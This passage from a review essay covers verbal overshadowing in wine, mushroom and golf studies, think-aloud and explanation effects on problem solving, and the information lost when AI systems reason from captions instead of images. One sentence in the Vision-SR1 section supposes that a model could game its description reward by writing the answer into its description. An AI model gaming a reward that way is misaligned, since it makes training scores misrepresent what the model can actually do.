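Another result from the second experiment is harder for the hypothesis to explain. Melcher and Schooler gave the descriptions to other students, who tried to pick out the mushroom from the words alone.

| Training of the person who wrote the description | Readers who picked the right mushroom | Writers who picked the right mushroom |
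|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 47% |
| Sorting photographs | 30% | 33% |
| Lecture | 29% | 54% |

People who had attended the lecture recognised the mushroom much more often than people who had only sorted photographs, but their descriptions were no more useful to readers. If the lecture protected them, it apparently did not do so by giving them more informative words. However, readers may not have understood the technical terms, in which case the test underestimated those descriptions. Alternatively, the lecture may have taught people to look at mushrooms part by part from the start, so that describing one did not change how they looked at it. This second explanation is a version of the processing shift and has less to do with vocabulary than with how people first perceive something.

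### Whether wine experts remember in words

If a good vocabulary protects experts, they might always be silently naming what they smell and remembering the names. Croijmans, Arshamian, Speed and Majid tested this in 2021 by asking wine experts and novices to remember the smells of wines, things related to wine, and common objects.

In the first experiment, some people named each smell and others only tried to remember it. In the second, a verbal task kept people from silently naming the smells. Experts remembered the wine smells better than novices did, but not the other smells, and this advantage did not depend on naming.

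An earlier conference paper, *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts*, describes what seems to be the first of these experiments, with 24 experts and 24 novices. The experts described smells more accurately and consistently than the novices, but those who were better at naming smells were no better at remembering them. Parr, White and Heatherbell (2004) had reached a similar conclusion in *Exploring the nature of wine expertise*, which tested 14 experts and 14 novices, and attributed the experts' better memory to perceptual skill.

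These results support one assumption behind the vocabulary-gap hypothesis, that people can become better at perceiving something without relying on words for it. They do not directly test whether vocabulary protects people from the harm that describing can do. Naming a smell while learning it is very different from spending four minutes describing a wine from memory. The conference experiment had only about 12 experts who named smells and 12 who did not, so it could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit or harm from naming.

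Croijmans told PsyPost (2021) that language might still matter in other ways, since it is hard to imagine training as a wine expert without it. A teacher who says "notice the vanilla" may help a student perceive it, even if the student later recognises vanilla without thinking of the word.

Some evidence suggests that regular drinkers do benefit from such help. Latour and Latour (2010), in *Bridging Aficionados' Perceptual and Conceptual Knowledge*, studied enthusiasts with plenty of wine experience but little formal knowledge. An aroma wheel, a chart of words for the smells in wine, improved their memory for what they tasted. But they used the wheel while tasting, so it may have directed their attention to qualities they would otherwise have missed. To show that the wheel protects against verbal overshadowing, researchers would need to compare the harm from describing a wine with and without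 it.

### What a language has words for

Languages also differ in which things are easy to name. Russian has two basic words for blue where English has one. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite research showing that Russian speakers are quicker to tell the two kinds of blue apart. They lose this advantage when they do a verbal task at the same time, which suggests that they were using the words. Wine experts kept their advantage during a verbal task, so their skill seems to depend less on naming.

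Most English speakers find smells harder to name than colours, and often have to describe a smell by mentioning something that has it, as the people in the 1996 wine study did when they wrote of oak, ashes and tobacco. Melcher and Schooler cite earlier findings that people struggle to name even familiar smells, and that the right label helps them recognise a smell later while a wrong one makes recognition worse. So a person with a poor vocabulary for smells could lose accuracy both by leaving things out and by choosing words that don't fit.

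If vocabulary protects people from verbal overshadowing, speakers of a language with more words for something should lose less accuracy after describing it. Researchers could ask Russian and English speakers to describe a shade of blue and then pick it out from similar shades. Russian speakers should do better when their two words for blue separate the right shade from the wrong ones. But if all the shades share one Russian name, the extra word won't help and might even shift their memory towards a typical example of the colour it names.

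Even a language with many words for colours leaves out most of the differences that people can see, so a larger vocabulary can reduce the gap between perception and description but can't remove it.

### Voices, music and maps

Verbal overshadowing should also affect memory for voices and music, because most people can recognise a friend's voice or a familiar tune far better than they can describe it. Schooler cites a 2002 study by Perfect, Hunt and Harris in which people were worse at recognising a voice after describing it. He also cites a study by Houser, Fiore and Schooler in which describing a piece of music impaired memory for it, but only on the first test. That study was an unpublished manuscript when he cited it, so it deserves less weight.

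These studies extend verbal overshadowing to hearing, but they do not show that ordinary listeners' judgment got worse because they lacked the words for what they heard. A stronger test would compare people who rarely listen to music, enthusiasts without training, and musicians who can name intervals and chords. If a vocabulary gap is the cause, describing the music should impair the enthusiasts' judgment most.

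A study of maps by Fiore and Schooler fits the idea more closely, because it compared two kinds of knowledge about the same map. After describing a map they had studied, people were worse at judging straight-line distances between places but no worse at remembering routes. A route ("turn left at the church") is easier to put into words than the layout of a whole town. The result supports the view that the harm depends on how well words fit the material, but it does not show that learning more words would prevent the harm.

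### Golfers who describe their putting

Skilled movement is another case in which people can do more than they can explain. Flegal and Anderson (2008), in *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, asked 80 golfers to putt from 183 centimetres until they holed three in a row. Half of the golfers then spent five minutes writing down every detail they could remember of how they had putted, while the other half did an unrelated verbal task. Everyone then putted again until they holed three in a row.

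Flegal and Anderson found that better golfers, who averaged 42.5 strokes over nine holes, needed about twice as many putts after describing their technique as those who had done an unrelated task. Describing it had no measurable effect on weaker golfers, who averaged 54.6 strokes. The researchers suggest that recalling facts about a skill competes with the memory system that controls practised movements.

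The doubling exaggerates the change in skill. A golfer who holes 65% of her putts needs about 7.5 attempts, on average, to hole three in a row, while one who holes 50% needs 14, so a fall of 15 percentage points is enough to nearly double the count. The count also depends heavily on luck. For the golfer who holes half her putts, its standard deviation is about 12 attempts. With only 20 golfers in each condition at each skill level, the size of the harm is very uncertain.

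The better golfers were not professionals, so the experiment supports only the claim that skill makes people more vulnerable to verbal overshadowing. In *Putting off the perfect putt?*, a University of St Andrews news release about the study, Anderson suggests that professionals who often talk about their technique might suffer less. That would fit the vocabulary-gap hypothesis, but the experiment did not test it.

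Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues (2012), in *Novice motor performance*, found signs that describing a skill can harm it, even in people who had never played golf before. The researchers taught 80 adults to putt. One group started far from the hole and missed often, which gave them reason to try conscious strategies. The other started very close, made few mistakes and had less need to think about technique. Half of each group then wrote about their putting for three minutes, while the others did word puzzles.

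If the vocabulary-gap hypothesis were right, describing their putting should have done more harm to the people who had made few mistakes, because they had learned to putt without forming many rules they could put into words. The number of putts holed out of 40 did not show this pattern.

| Practice and task | Last practice round | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Many mistakes, described putting | 26.3 | 28.8 |
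| Many mistakes, did puzzles | 24.8 | 30.5 |
| Few mistakes, described putting | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| Few mistakes, did puzzles | 30.6 | 28.9 |

Among people who had made many mistakes, describers improved significantly less than those who did puzzles. Chauvel and colleagues suggest that writing distorted the conscious rules these people relied on. But the describers were 1.5 putts ahead before they wrote anything, which accounts for nearly half of the difference in improvement.

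Among people who had made many mistakes in practice, describers holed 1.7 fewer putts on the final test than the puzzle group; among those who had made few, the difference was 1.1. These differences are too small and uncertain to show whether describing harmed either the people who had made many mistakes or those who had made few, or which it harmed more. The experiment therefore doesn't support the hypothesis, but it is also only weak evidence against it.

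### Professionals who analyse what they do

Some skilled people seem to think in words while they work. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, researchers asked golfers to say their thoughts aloud as they putted. More skilled golfers reported more thoughts than less skilled ones, but did not differ significantly from them in how often they thought about the mechanics of the movement. The researchers conclude that golfers improve partly by learning to plan and analyse their shots better.

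This result is compatible with Flegal and Anderson's. A golfer can plan a putt in words ("it breaks left, so aim right of the hole") and still make the stroke from habit. Flegal and Anderson asked people to recall everything they had focused on while putting, which could have drawn their attention to movements they normally make without thinking. What people describe may therefore matter as much as how skilled they are.

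Lesgold and colleagues found in 1988 that radiologists tended to become less accurate at diagnosing lung abnormalities partway through their specialist training. They suggested that trainees learn to recognise patterns quickly but take longer to learn how to reason about them, and that the newer skill temporarily interferes. Melcher and Schooler see a parallel with their regular wine drinkers. They also cite a study of children balancing blocks with hidden weights. Younger children succeeded by feel, while older ones failed because they insisted on balancing each block at its centre. Most of the older children succeeded once they closed their eyes.

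Both findings show that a half-learned theory can interfere with a skill, but neither study tested whether describing something causes the interference. A direct test in radiology would show trainees and senior radiologists a scan, randomly assign them to describe it or do an unrelated task, and then ask them to recognise it among similar scans.

Even that test would differ from a radiologist's usual work, in which the scan stays on the screen while she writes her report. Forensic examiners who compare two faces or fingerprints can also keep looking at both. An examiner who writes "wide nose" can look again and correct herself, whereas a witness has only her memory. The harm that describing a wine or a face does to memory is therefore a poor guide to how much writing a comparison would harm an examiner's judgment.

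### How well the hypothesis survives

Studies of wine, mushrooms and golf give some support to the claim that perceptual skill makes people more vulnerable to verbal overshadowing. The mushroom training study is the most persuasive, because people did not choose their own level of skill. But Hughson and Boakes found the opposite with experienced wine drinkers, and the supporting experiments are so small that a few unpublished failures would change the conclusion.

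There is much less evidence that vocabulary protects people from verbal overshadowing. That evidence comes mainly from 25 wine experts, whose results are too uncertain to show that they were immune, and from a lecture about mushrooms that seemed to hurt in one experiment and help in the next. The prediction that people with moderate experience suffer most is plausible but unproven, because it depends on both claims.

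A larger wine study could settle much of this. If describing a wine lowers regular drinkers' scores by half a standard deviation but doesn't affect experts' scores, researchers would need about 125 people in each of four groups, or 500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Melcher and Schooler compared 43 regular drinkers with 25 experts.

Recruiting 250 wine experts would be difficult, and they would still differ from regular drinkers in more than vocabulary. It might be easier to have many regular drinkers taste the same wines over several weeks, and to teach a randomly chosen half the words for what they are tasting. If describing a new wine then worsened the judgment of only those who had not learned the words, the result would be hard to explain without a vocabulary gap.

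## Thinking aloud and explaining in problem solving, learning and choice

The witnesses, wine drinkers and golfers in the earlier experiments described something they had already seen, tasted or done. People can also put their thoughts into words while they work on a problem, or explain why they prefer one thing to another. Psychologists have a practical reason to ask whether this does harm. Many of them study thinking by asking people to talk as they think, and their data are misleading if talking changes the thinking.

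### Three kinds of verbalisation

Someone who thinks aloud says her thoughts as they occur, without tidying them up for a listener. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, give the example of a person multiplying 24 by 36 in her head, who might say "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four". She would have gone through these steps anyway. A witness who describes a face from memory, by contrast, has to find words for something she took in without any. A person who explains what she did or chose must also give reasons, which she may never have thought about.

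According to Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, talking changes how people think only if the instructions ask for information they would not otherwise attend to. They distinguish three levels:

- **Level 1:** the thought is already in words, and the person says it.
- **Level 2:** the thought is an image or something else without words, and the person translates it. This takes time but should not change what she thinks next.
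- **Level 3:** the person has to select, infer or invent something to report, such as every hazard she notices while driving, or her motives. She now attends to things she would have ignored, so her performance may change.

Thinking aloud belongs to the first two levels and explaining to the third. Describing from memory can belong to either group, depending on the instructions. A witness who reports only what comes to mind is mostly translating the memory into words, while one who has to fill 25 lines must also generate details. This may be why only the 25-line instruction clearly did harm in the experiment by Meissner and colleagues.

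Ericsson and Simon's account predicts that explaining will change something, but not that the change will be harmful. In their 1998 article, they report that the change is mostly for the better. People who have to make their reasoning clear to someone else tend to choose more orderly methods. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1994 experiment by Chi and colleagues, in which students who had to explain the material to themselves understood and remembered it better than a control group.

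They also report that about 30 studies published after their first review agreed with their account, and that properly instructed people followed the same sequence of thoughts aloud as in silence. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) later used a meta-analysis to defend the same conclusion about thinking aloud. But the average effect over many tasks can be close to zero even if talking does harm on a few of them. Thinking aloud may also miss thoughts that people cannot easily put into words, even if it leaves performance unchanged.

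Thinking aloud can also help. Charness (2021) recalls in *Contributions of K. Anders Ericsson to Experimental Cognitive Psychology* that it raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about abstract patterns, by nearly a standard deviation. The laboratory found the improvement again in a second sample, but not in younger adults or on the other tasks it tried.

Explaining does not help everyone either. Blech gave 89 people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Those who said they were experts needed fewer moves when they had to justify each one, but novices needed more.

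### Problems that need a sudden change of view

How can someone walk on the surface of a lake for 20 minutes without sinking? The lake is frozen, but this is hard to see for anyone who imagines open water. Psychologists call this an *insight problem* because the solver has to abandon her first interpretation, and the answer often comes suddenly. People tend to fall silent just before they find the answer, and they are poor at judging how close they are to it.

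Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, took this as evidence that much of problem solving happens outside awareness. In their account, a useful memory, such as the fact that lakes can freeze, gradually becomes more active until the person notices it. They predicted that talking would hold the person's attention on easily expressed thoughts and so prevent the person from noticing the memory.

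In their first two experiments, students had six minutes of working time for each of six insight problems. After two minutes, the experimenters interrupted them for 90 seconds. Some students wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem, and others did a crossword. The students who wrote solved 36% of the problems in the first experiment and 37% in the second, compared with 46% and 48% for the crossword group. In the second experiment, a third group that worked without a break solved 51%, so the crossword break does not seem to have helped.

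However, more than half of the gap in the first experiment appeared before anyone had written anything. By the interruption, the writers had solved 15% of the problems and the crossword group 22%. In the second experiment, about a third of the gap was there before the interruption. The students knew from the start that they would have to report their strategies, and Schooler and colleagues suggest that they were already putting their thoughts into words. The two groups may also have differed in ability, because the researchers assigned whole sessions of up to four people to one condition, as in the 1990 face experiment.

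The third and fourth experiments challenge Ericsson and Simon more directly, because the students only had to say their thoughts as they came. This time the researchers tested everyone individually, on three insight problems and three problems of similar difficulty that people can solve step by step. In the fourth experiment, thinking aloud lowered the success rate by 35 percentage points on insight problems but by less than 2 on step-by-step problems. The third experiment showed the same contrast. If talking had merely used up attention or made people nervous, it should have hurt performance on both kinds of problem.

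Some students in the fourth experiment received a hint that they might be stuck in the wrong approach. Among them, thinking aloud lowered success by 22 points on insight problems and 29 points on step-by-step problems. Schooler and colleagues, who had not firmly predicted this result, suggest that the hint made people search for a trick in problems that had none. The result means that the harm from thinking aloud does not depend only on the type of problem.

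The 35-point difference probably overstates how much thinking aloud harms performance on insight problems in general, because the researchers picked the three problems that had shown the most harm in the first two experiments. New students also did worse on these problems when thinking aloud, so the harm was probably not a fluke.

### Insight problems or spatial problems?

Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010), in *Verbalization and problem solving*, noticed that the two sets of problems also differed in how spatial they were. At least two of the three insight problems had a large spatial element. One asked people to turn a triangle of coins upside down by moving only three coins. The step-by-step problems were mostly verbal. Thinking aloud may therefore have made people do worse because they had to translate shapes into words, whether or not the problem required insight.

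Two earlier studies had not found this harm. In 2004, Fleck and Weisberg used the candle problem, in which people must fix a candle to a wall by seeing that a box of tacks can serve as a shelf. They gave people more practice at thinking aloud than Schooler's team had, and found no difference between 34 people who thought aloud and 18 who worked silently. This is weak evidence, because the margin of error with such small groups is nearly 30 percentage points. Weisberg (2006) also found no effect on three insight problems, with 55 people in each group.

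Gilhooly and colleagues then ran a broader test. They gave 80 students 32 problems, eight of each of four kinds, with four minutes per problem. Half the students thought aloud. The averages below leave out problems that nearly everyone or hardly anyone solved.

| Type of problem | Solved in silence | Solved while thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Insight, verbal | 65% | 64% |
| Insight, spatial | 49% | 42% |
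| Step-by-step, verbal | 54% | 61% |
| Step-by-step, spatial | 41% | 35% |

Thinking aloud seemed to hurt people slightly on spatial problems and help them slightly on verbal ones, and it made no detectable difference whether the problem required insight. The solution rates for individual problems show losses on 12 of the 16 spatial problems and only 3 of the 16 verbal ones. (Gilhooly and colleagues count 14 spatial problems.)

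The 7-point loss for spatial insight problems has a margin of error of about 12 points, so an average loss of 35 points is very unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Researchers would need about 250 people per group, instead of 40, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point loss.

The difference between spatial and verbal problems is only modestly significant (p is about 0.04), and some individual problems don't fit the pattern. The two insight problems on which the think-aloud group did significantly worse were both verbal. In one, lilies double in number every day and cover a lake in 60 days, and the solver has to work out when they cover half of it. The third significant loss was on Raven's matrices, where thinking aloud had helped Charness's older adults. With about 30 comparisons, we would expect one or two significant results by chance.

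The poorer performance on spatial problems may not contradict Ericsson and Simon, who expected that translating thoughts into words would slow people down. Under a four-minute limit, people who work more slowly will solve fewer problems, even if their thinking goes through the same steps.

### A recent result in the other direction

Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, found much larger effects. They gave 60 students an insight problem, which was to move one of the five lines that form a deer so that the deer looks in another direction. Another 60 had to replace letters with numbers to make a sum correct. Everyone had ten minutes, and half of each group had to talk.

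| Problem | Solved in silence | Solved while talking |
|---|---|---|
| Deer (insight) | 57% | 13% |
| Letters and numbers (step-by-step) | 30% | 80% |

Each difference has a margin of error of a little over 20 points, so neither is plausibly due to chance. But with only one problem of each kind, the experiment has the same weakness as the one from 1993. The insight problem is a drawing and the other is arithmetic, so the results could reflect a difference between spatial and verbal material rather than between insight and non-insight problems.

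The students also had to explain the procedure they were using, which goes beyond thinking aloud. Keeping track of the steps helps someone doing a sum, but someone moving lines around at random has no procedure to explain, and may feel pressed to invent one and stick to it. The results are therefore compatible with Ericsson and Simon's claim that explaining changes how people think, but they are weaker evidence about people who only voice their thoughts.

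Speech itself does not seem to be the problem. Macchi and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Ball and colleagues in which people solved more insight problems when they repeated numbers aloud than when they worked in silence. Ball and colleagues argue that repeating numbers blocked the inner speech that keeps people fixed on a wrong approach. If so, inner speech somewhat hinders even people who work in silence, which would make the harm from thinking aloud harder to detect in a comparison with silence.

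To separate the effects of thinking aloud and explaining, researchers need to compare both with silence on the same problems. In a student thesis, *The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving*, Nkenguruke (2026) made this comparison with spatial and verbal problems and found no significant change in solution rates. With 28 participants, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

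### Rules that people can follow but not state

An *artificial grammar* is a set of rules for making strings of letters. Here is a simple one:

1. Write T.
2. Write P as many times as you like, or not at all.
3. Write X and stop, or write V and go back to step 2.

This grammar allows TX, TPPX and TPVPPX, but not TPXP, because nothing can follow X. In a typical experiment, people study strings from a more complicated grammar without seeing the rules, and then judge whether new strings follow the same pattern. They do better than chance, although they usually can't explain how they decide.

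In 1976, Reber found that people did worse at this task if he told them to look for the rules. Some experiments have found this harm and others have not, according to *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which later gave such tasks to AI models. The harm could arise if someone who has studied TPX, TPPX and TPPPX decides that every string needs a P, and then wrongly rejects TX. A person who only has a feeling for which strings look right is less likely to make that mistake.

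Reber's instruction changed how people learned the strings, so it may have hurt their learning before they put anything into words. Fallshore and Schooler (1993) followed the procedure used with faces more closely. Everyone memorised strings in the same way, and then half described the rules they thought they had learned. Those who described the rules did significantly worse when applying their knowledge in a new task. Fallshore and Schooler called this preliminary evidence.

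The result fits recoding interference better than the idea that describing disrupts the perception of whole faces, because the task used strings of letters. Someone who writes down half of the rules and then relies on those notes will misjudge the strings that depend on the other half. However, a broader version of the processing shift, in which describing makes people analyse the strings instead of trusting their impressions, would predict the same result.

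### Explaining when the rule has exceptions

Explaining often helps people learn because it leads them to look for a general pattern, but this can mislead them when the pattern has exceptions. Suppose someone has to learn to sort ten cars into two types. Colour gives the right answer for eight of them, and she has to memorise the other two. If she has to explain why each car belongs to its type, she will probably discover the colour rule quickly and then keep applying it to the two exceptions.

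Liu and colleagues report that in a 2013 study by Williams and colleagues, people who had to explain learned more slowly and made more errors when a broad, simple pattern had exceptions. In other experiments by Williams and Lombrozo, explaining had helped people discover such patterns.

This harm differs from the harm to face recognition because the learner has the words she needs. She can say "the red car is type B", and she could state every exception if she knew it. Explaining hurts her because it leads her to prefer a tidy rule over the facts. Telling her to expect exceptions might therefore protect her, while a larger vocabulary would not.

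### Giving reasons for preferences

Schooler and colleagues describe a 1991 study in which Wilson and Schooler asked people to taste and rate several brands of strawberry jam. Some wrote down the reasons for their preferences before rating the jams. Those who gave no reasons agreed quite well with taste experts from the magazine *Consumer Reports*, but those who gave reasons showed little agreement with the experts.

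Wilson and Schooler concluded that people based their ratings on the qualities they could name and ignored the rest. The ratings closely matched the attitudes they had expressed in writing. This match is weak evidence on its own, because people may write reasons to fit an opinion they already hold. But if they had only been justifying their first impressions, their ratings should have agreed with the experts' as closely as the other participants' ratings did.

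It is less clear that their judgment got worse. A person who prefers a sweet, runny jam to the one experts recommend has not made a mistake. The experiment shows that giving reasons can change what people say they like, and the comparison with experts makes it plausible that the change was for the worse. A better measure would be whether people are still happy with their choice some weeks later.

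Choosing an apartment raises a similar question, because people have to combine many features into one judgment. Liu and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Dijksterhuis as evidence that people sometimes choose worse after deliberating about such options, and suggest that this is because people cannot keep all the features in mind. Psychologists dispute whether the effect is real. Even if it is, it would be poor evidence that putting thoughts into words harms judgment, because people can deliberate without explaining anything, and a written list would help them keep track of the features.

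### Which kinds of talking do harm

Saying one's thoughts as they come is the safest of the three kinds of verbalisation. Claims that it harms insight are based largely on a few problems, and the broadest test found a small loss on spatial problems instead. It may still slow people down, which matters when there is a deadline.

Explaining has larger effects than thinking aloud, both helpful and harmful. It tends to help when a problem has steps that people can state and check, and it can hurt when they have to abandon their first approach, learn exceptions or judge by taste. The evidence for the benefits is broader than the evidence for the harms. The experiments on exceptions and on jam fit together plausibly, but each kind of harm needs a large replication before anyone can say how big it is.

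The evidence that describing something from memory harms problem solving or learning is weaker than the evidence that it harms face recognition when the lineup immediately follows the description. A single preliminary experiment with artificial grammars suggests that the harm extends to rules people have learned without noticing.

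## What is lost when an AI system reasons from a caption

People who describe a face or explain a choice can still use what they saw, but a caption-then-reason pipeline has to answer from the words alone. Developers build such pipelines anyway because they can pair a small captioning model with whichever text model reasons best.

### Where the details disappear

A pipeline answers a question about a photograph in four steps:

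1. An image encoder converts the photograph into lists of numbers. Very fine detail can disappear here, as it can in a model that answers directly.
2. A vision-language model writes a caption from those numbers. It mentions some objects and properties, leaves out the rest, and turns exact shades and distances into words such as "brown" and "near". It can also make mistakes.
3. The system passes the caption to a text model, without the photograph.
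4. The text model reasons and answers. If it needs a detail that the caption lacks, it can only guess or decline to answer.

Most of the loss that a direct model would avoid happens in the second step. Xie and Alanwar point out that a photograph of a car takes up a few hundred thousand bytes, while the word "car" takes up a few. A text could list the colour of every pixel and lose nothing, but captions are useful because they are short. The captioning model therefore has to choose what to mention, often before anyone has asked the question.

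### The limit on what a caption can carry

Let *X* be the image, *C* the caption and *A* the right answer to a question about the image. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *X*) is the number of bits by which the image reduces uncertainty about the answer, where one bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely answers. If the captioning model works from the image alone, the caption can depend on the answer only through the image:

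*A* → *X* → *C*

A theorem called the *data processing inequality* then guarantees that

*I*(*A*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*)

A caption written without access to the question cannot contain more information about the answer than the image does. It contains as much only if it keeps everything in the image that is relevant to the answer.

The same rule applies to *R*, the reasoning that the text model writes from the caption. Since *I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *C*), thinking for longer can't recover a detail missing from the caption. Giving the captioning model the question helps it choose the details that matter, but doesn't remove the limit.

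The inequality concerns how much information is available, and a model may use only part of it. A caption can therefore lead to better answers than the image if the text model uses the caption much better than the vision-language model uses the image.

### Five faces that fit the same caption

The numbers in this example come from a face test described in the next section. A system receives a photograph of a man and has to find him among five candidates shown in other photographs. The captions mention seven attributes, such as age, eye colour and hair colour, and all five candidates share all seven.

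Before the system reads the captions, each of the five candidates is equally likely to be the right one, so it needs about 2.3 bits of information (log₂ 5) to identify him. The captions fit all five equally well, so it still needs 2.3 bits after reading them, and its accuracy stays at 20%, the same as guessing.

The seven attributes could rule out most people in a city, but they can't distinguish these candidates, who share all seven. The table shows what one more detail would add if the captioning model detected it wherever it appeared.

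| Detail added to the seven attributes | Candidates that still fit | Bits supplied | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 20% |
| "Freckled", which fits the right man and one other | 2 | 1.3 | 50% |
| "Scarred", which fits only the right man | 1 | 2.3 | 100% |

These are lucky cases, because the right man has the unusual feature. If two of the five have freckles and the right man is equally likely to be any of the five, the system guesses between two men 40% of the time and among three men 60%. Its average accuracy is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 40%. A single yes-or-no detail can't raise the average above 40%, however it divides the five. To tell all five apart, the captions would need at least three such details, since two give only four combinations.

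Mentioning a detail in only one of two captions is worse than leaving it out of both. If the captioning model overlooks the freckles in one photograph of the right man but mentions them in the other, the text model will probably rule him out.

### Comparing captions with images

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BLINK*, tested how much of several benchmarks a model could solve from captions. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, described each image in detail without receiving the question. A text-only version of GPT-4 then answered from the description. The results depended heavily on the questions:

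- On MMBench, a set of general questions about pictures, the captions led to a score 5.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4V achieved with the images.
- On MMMU, which has college-level questions with figures, the captions led to a score of 47.2%, which was 9.6 points lower than GPT-4V's.
- On BLINK, the researchers' own benchmark, the text model did no better than chance.

Many MMBench questions only require a model to recognise something. One asks why a hummingbird is called ruby-throated, and a text model that knows about birds can answer it from a caption that names the bird. BLINK has 14 tasks that most people can do at a glance, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera or finding the same point in two photographs. The captions described where the marked points were, but exact positions are hard to put into words.

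The images contained the answers. People scored 95.7% on BLINK, and a specialised vision program matched points between photographs with 96.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. But even with the images, GPT-4V scored only 51% overall, 13 points above chance, so replacing them with captions could not lower its score by much more than that. The caption test on BLINK therefore underestimates how much information the captions lost.

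*Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) varied both the model that wrote the descriptions and the model that answered from them. It used MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions chosen because models can't answer them without the image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the describing model was told what to look for.

| Model that described the image | GPT-3.5 answers from text | GPT-4 Turbo answers from text | Llama 3 70B answers from text | Describing model answers from the image |
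|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.7 | 56.9 | 59.3 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4V | 48.5 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 44.1 | 48.4 | 47.7 | 51.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 38.5 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 33.1 |

When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, a better text model reduced the gap between text and image from 7 points to about 2. When GPT-4o answered from its own descriptions, it scored about 61%, as high as its score with the images. This comparison is the fairest, because the same model did the reasoning both times.

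The smallest model, LLaVA-v1.5 7B, scored lower with the images than three text models did with its descriptions of them. The descriptions can't have contained more information than the images, so the text models must have reasoned better. But all three scored about 38%. Once a text model has used all the information in a poor description, a more capable one can't do better with it.

### Why the gap sometimes closes

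A captioning model can write a better description if it knows what to look for. In *Prism*, a text model read the question and wrote a short instruction for the captioning model. For a question about the smallest bar in a chart, the instruction was to report the heights of all the bars. With GPT-4o as the captioning model and GPT-3.5 as the reasoner, such instructions raised the score from 48.4% to 54.5%. The gain was 10 points on questions about fine detail but only 3 on questions about the overall scene, which a general description usually covers.

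Giving the captioning model the question works well when the question names the missing detail. If the question is "How tall is the smallest bar?", the model knows to include that bar's height in the caption. But "Which of these five is the same man?" doesn't mention freckles or any other feature to look for. The model would have to compare the photographs to find out which features differ, and by then it would have done most of the task.

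Stronger text reasoners help for a different reason, because they can work out facts that the caption implies but doesn't state. If a caption gives two angles of a triangle and the question asks for the third, a good reasoner can calculate it. It still can't recover details that don't follow from the caption.

Both parts of the pipeline have improved since 2024. In *MetaCaptioner* (2025), a captioning model with 8 billion parameters described the images, and a text model with 32 billion answered the questions. Together they scored 66.8% on MMMU and 65.1% on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about figures. In the tests by Qiao and colleagues, GPT-4o had scored 62.8% and 56.5% when it was given the images. The two studies differ too much for a precise comparison, but by 2025 a system that reasoned only from captions could compete with a leading model from the year before that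 saw the images.

Longer captions probably account for some of the improvement. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025) found that a captioning model with 32 billion parameters wrote much longer and more comprehensive descriptions than one with 3 billion. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a small text-only reasoner could answer more than 75% of a large set of visual reasoning questions using captions from models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

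Captions also work well when the image is mostly text. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) describes an earlier study of Brazilian university entrance exams in which GPT-4 often did better with written transcriptions of the figures than with the figures themselves. Exam figures are full of labels, numbers and tables, which a caption can copy almost exactly. Likewise, writing down the robber's words did no harm in the 1990 experiments.

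Researchers can replace a model's caption with one written by a person to find out whether its errors come from perception or reasoning. *Lost in Perception* (2026) does this for physics and geometry problems and treats the resulting score as the upper bound on reasoning performance. The score is an upper bound only if the human caption includes everything the problem requires. A caption that omits a side length needed to solve a triangle problem would make the model's reasoning look worse than it is.

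### Training a model to leave nothing out

In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to close the gap by rewarding complete descriptions during training. The model answers each question twice. The first time, it receives the image and the question, writes a description, reasons and answers. The second time, it receives only the question and its own description. It earns one reward for a correct answer with the image and another for a correct answer without it.

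Li and colleagues trained three models on about 47,000 examples and tested them on seven benchmarks of visual understanding and mathematics. To isolate the effect of the second reward, they also trained each model with a reward for the final answer alone. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and description rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
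| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL 7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The description reward added 1.5 to 3.5 points. For the two Qwen models, most of the improvement came from ordinary training on answers. All these models still had the image when they answered, so the scores show that writing fuller descriptions can help such models, but they don't measure how well the descriptions could replace the image.

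The researchers also counted how often a model answered correctly even though another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not get the right answer from the first model's description. For the 7B Qwen model, this happened on 9.8% of questions with the description reward and 10.1% without it. Li and colleagues interpret these cases as guesses based on general knowledge. In some of them, the model may instead have used a detail of the image that it never wrote down.

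The method has another weakness. A model could earn the description reward by working out the answer first and including it in the description, which would then be enough to answer that question but useless for any other.

### What happens when the cycle repeats

The loss is easy to see when one model captions an image, another draws a new image from the caption, and the cycle repeats. The new image looks as detailed as the first, but the image generator fills in every detail the caption left out without access to the original. If *X*₀ is the original image, *C*₁ its caption and *X*₂ the image drawn from that caption, then the mutual information satisfies *I*(*X*₀; *X*₂) ≤ *I*(*X*₀; *C*₁). The new image therefore carries no more information about the original than the caption does, and further rounds can only preserve or lose what remains.

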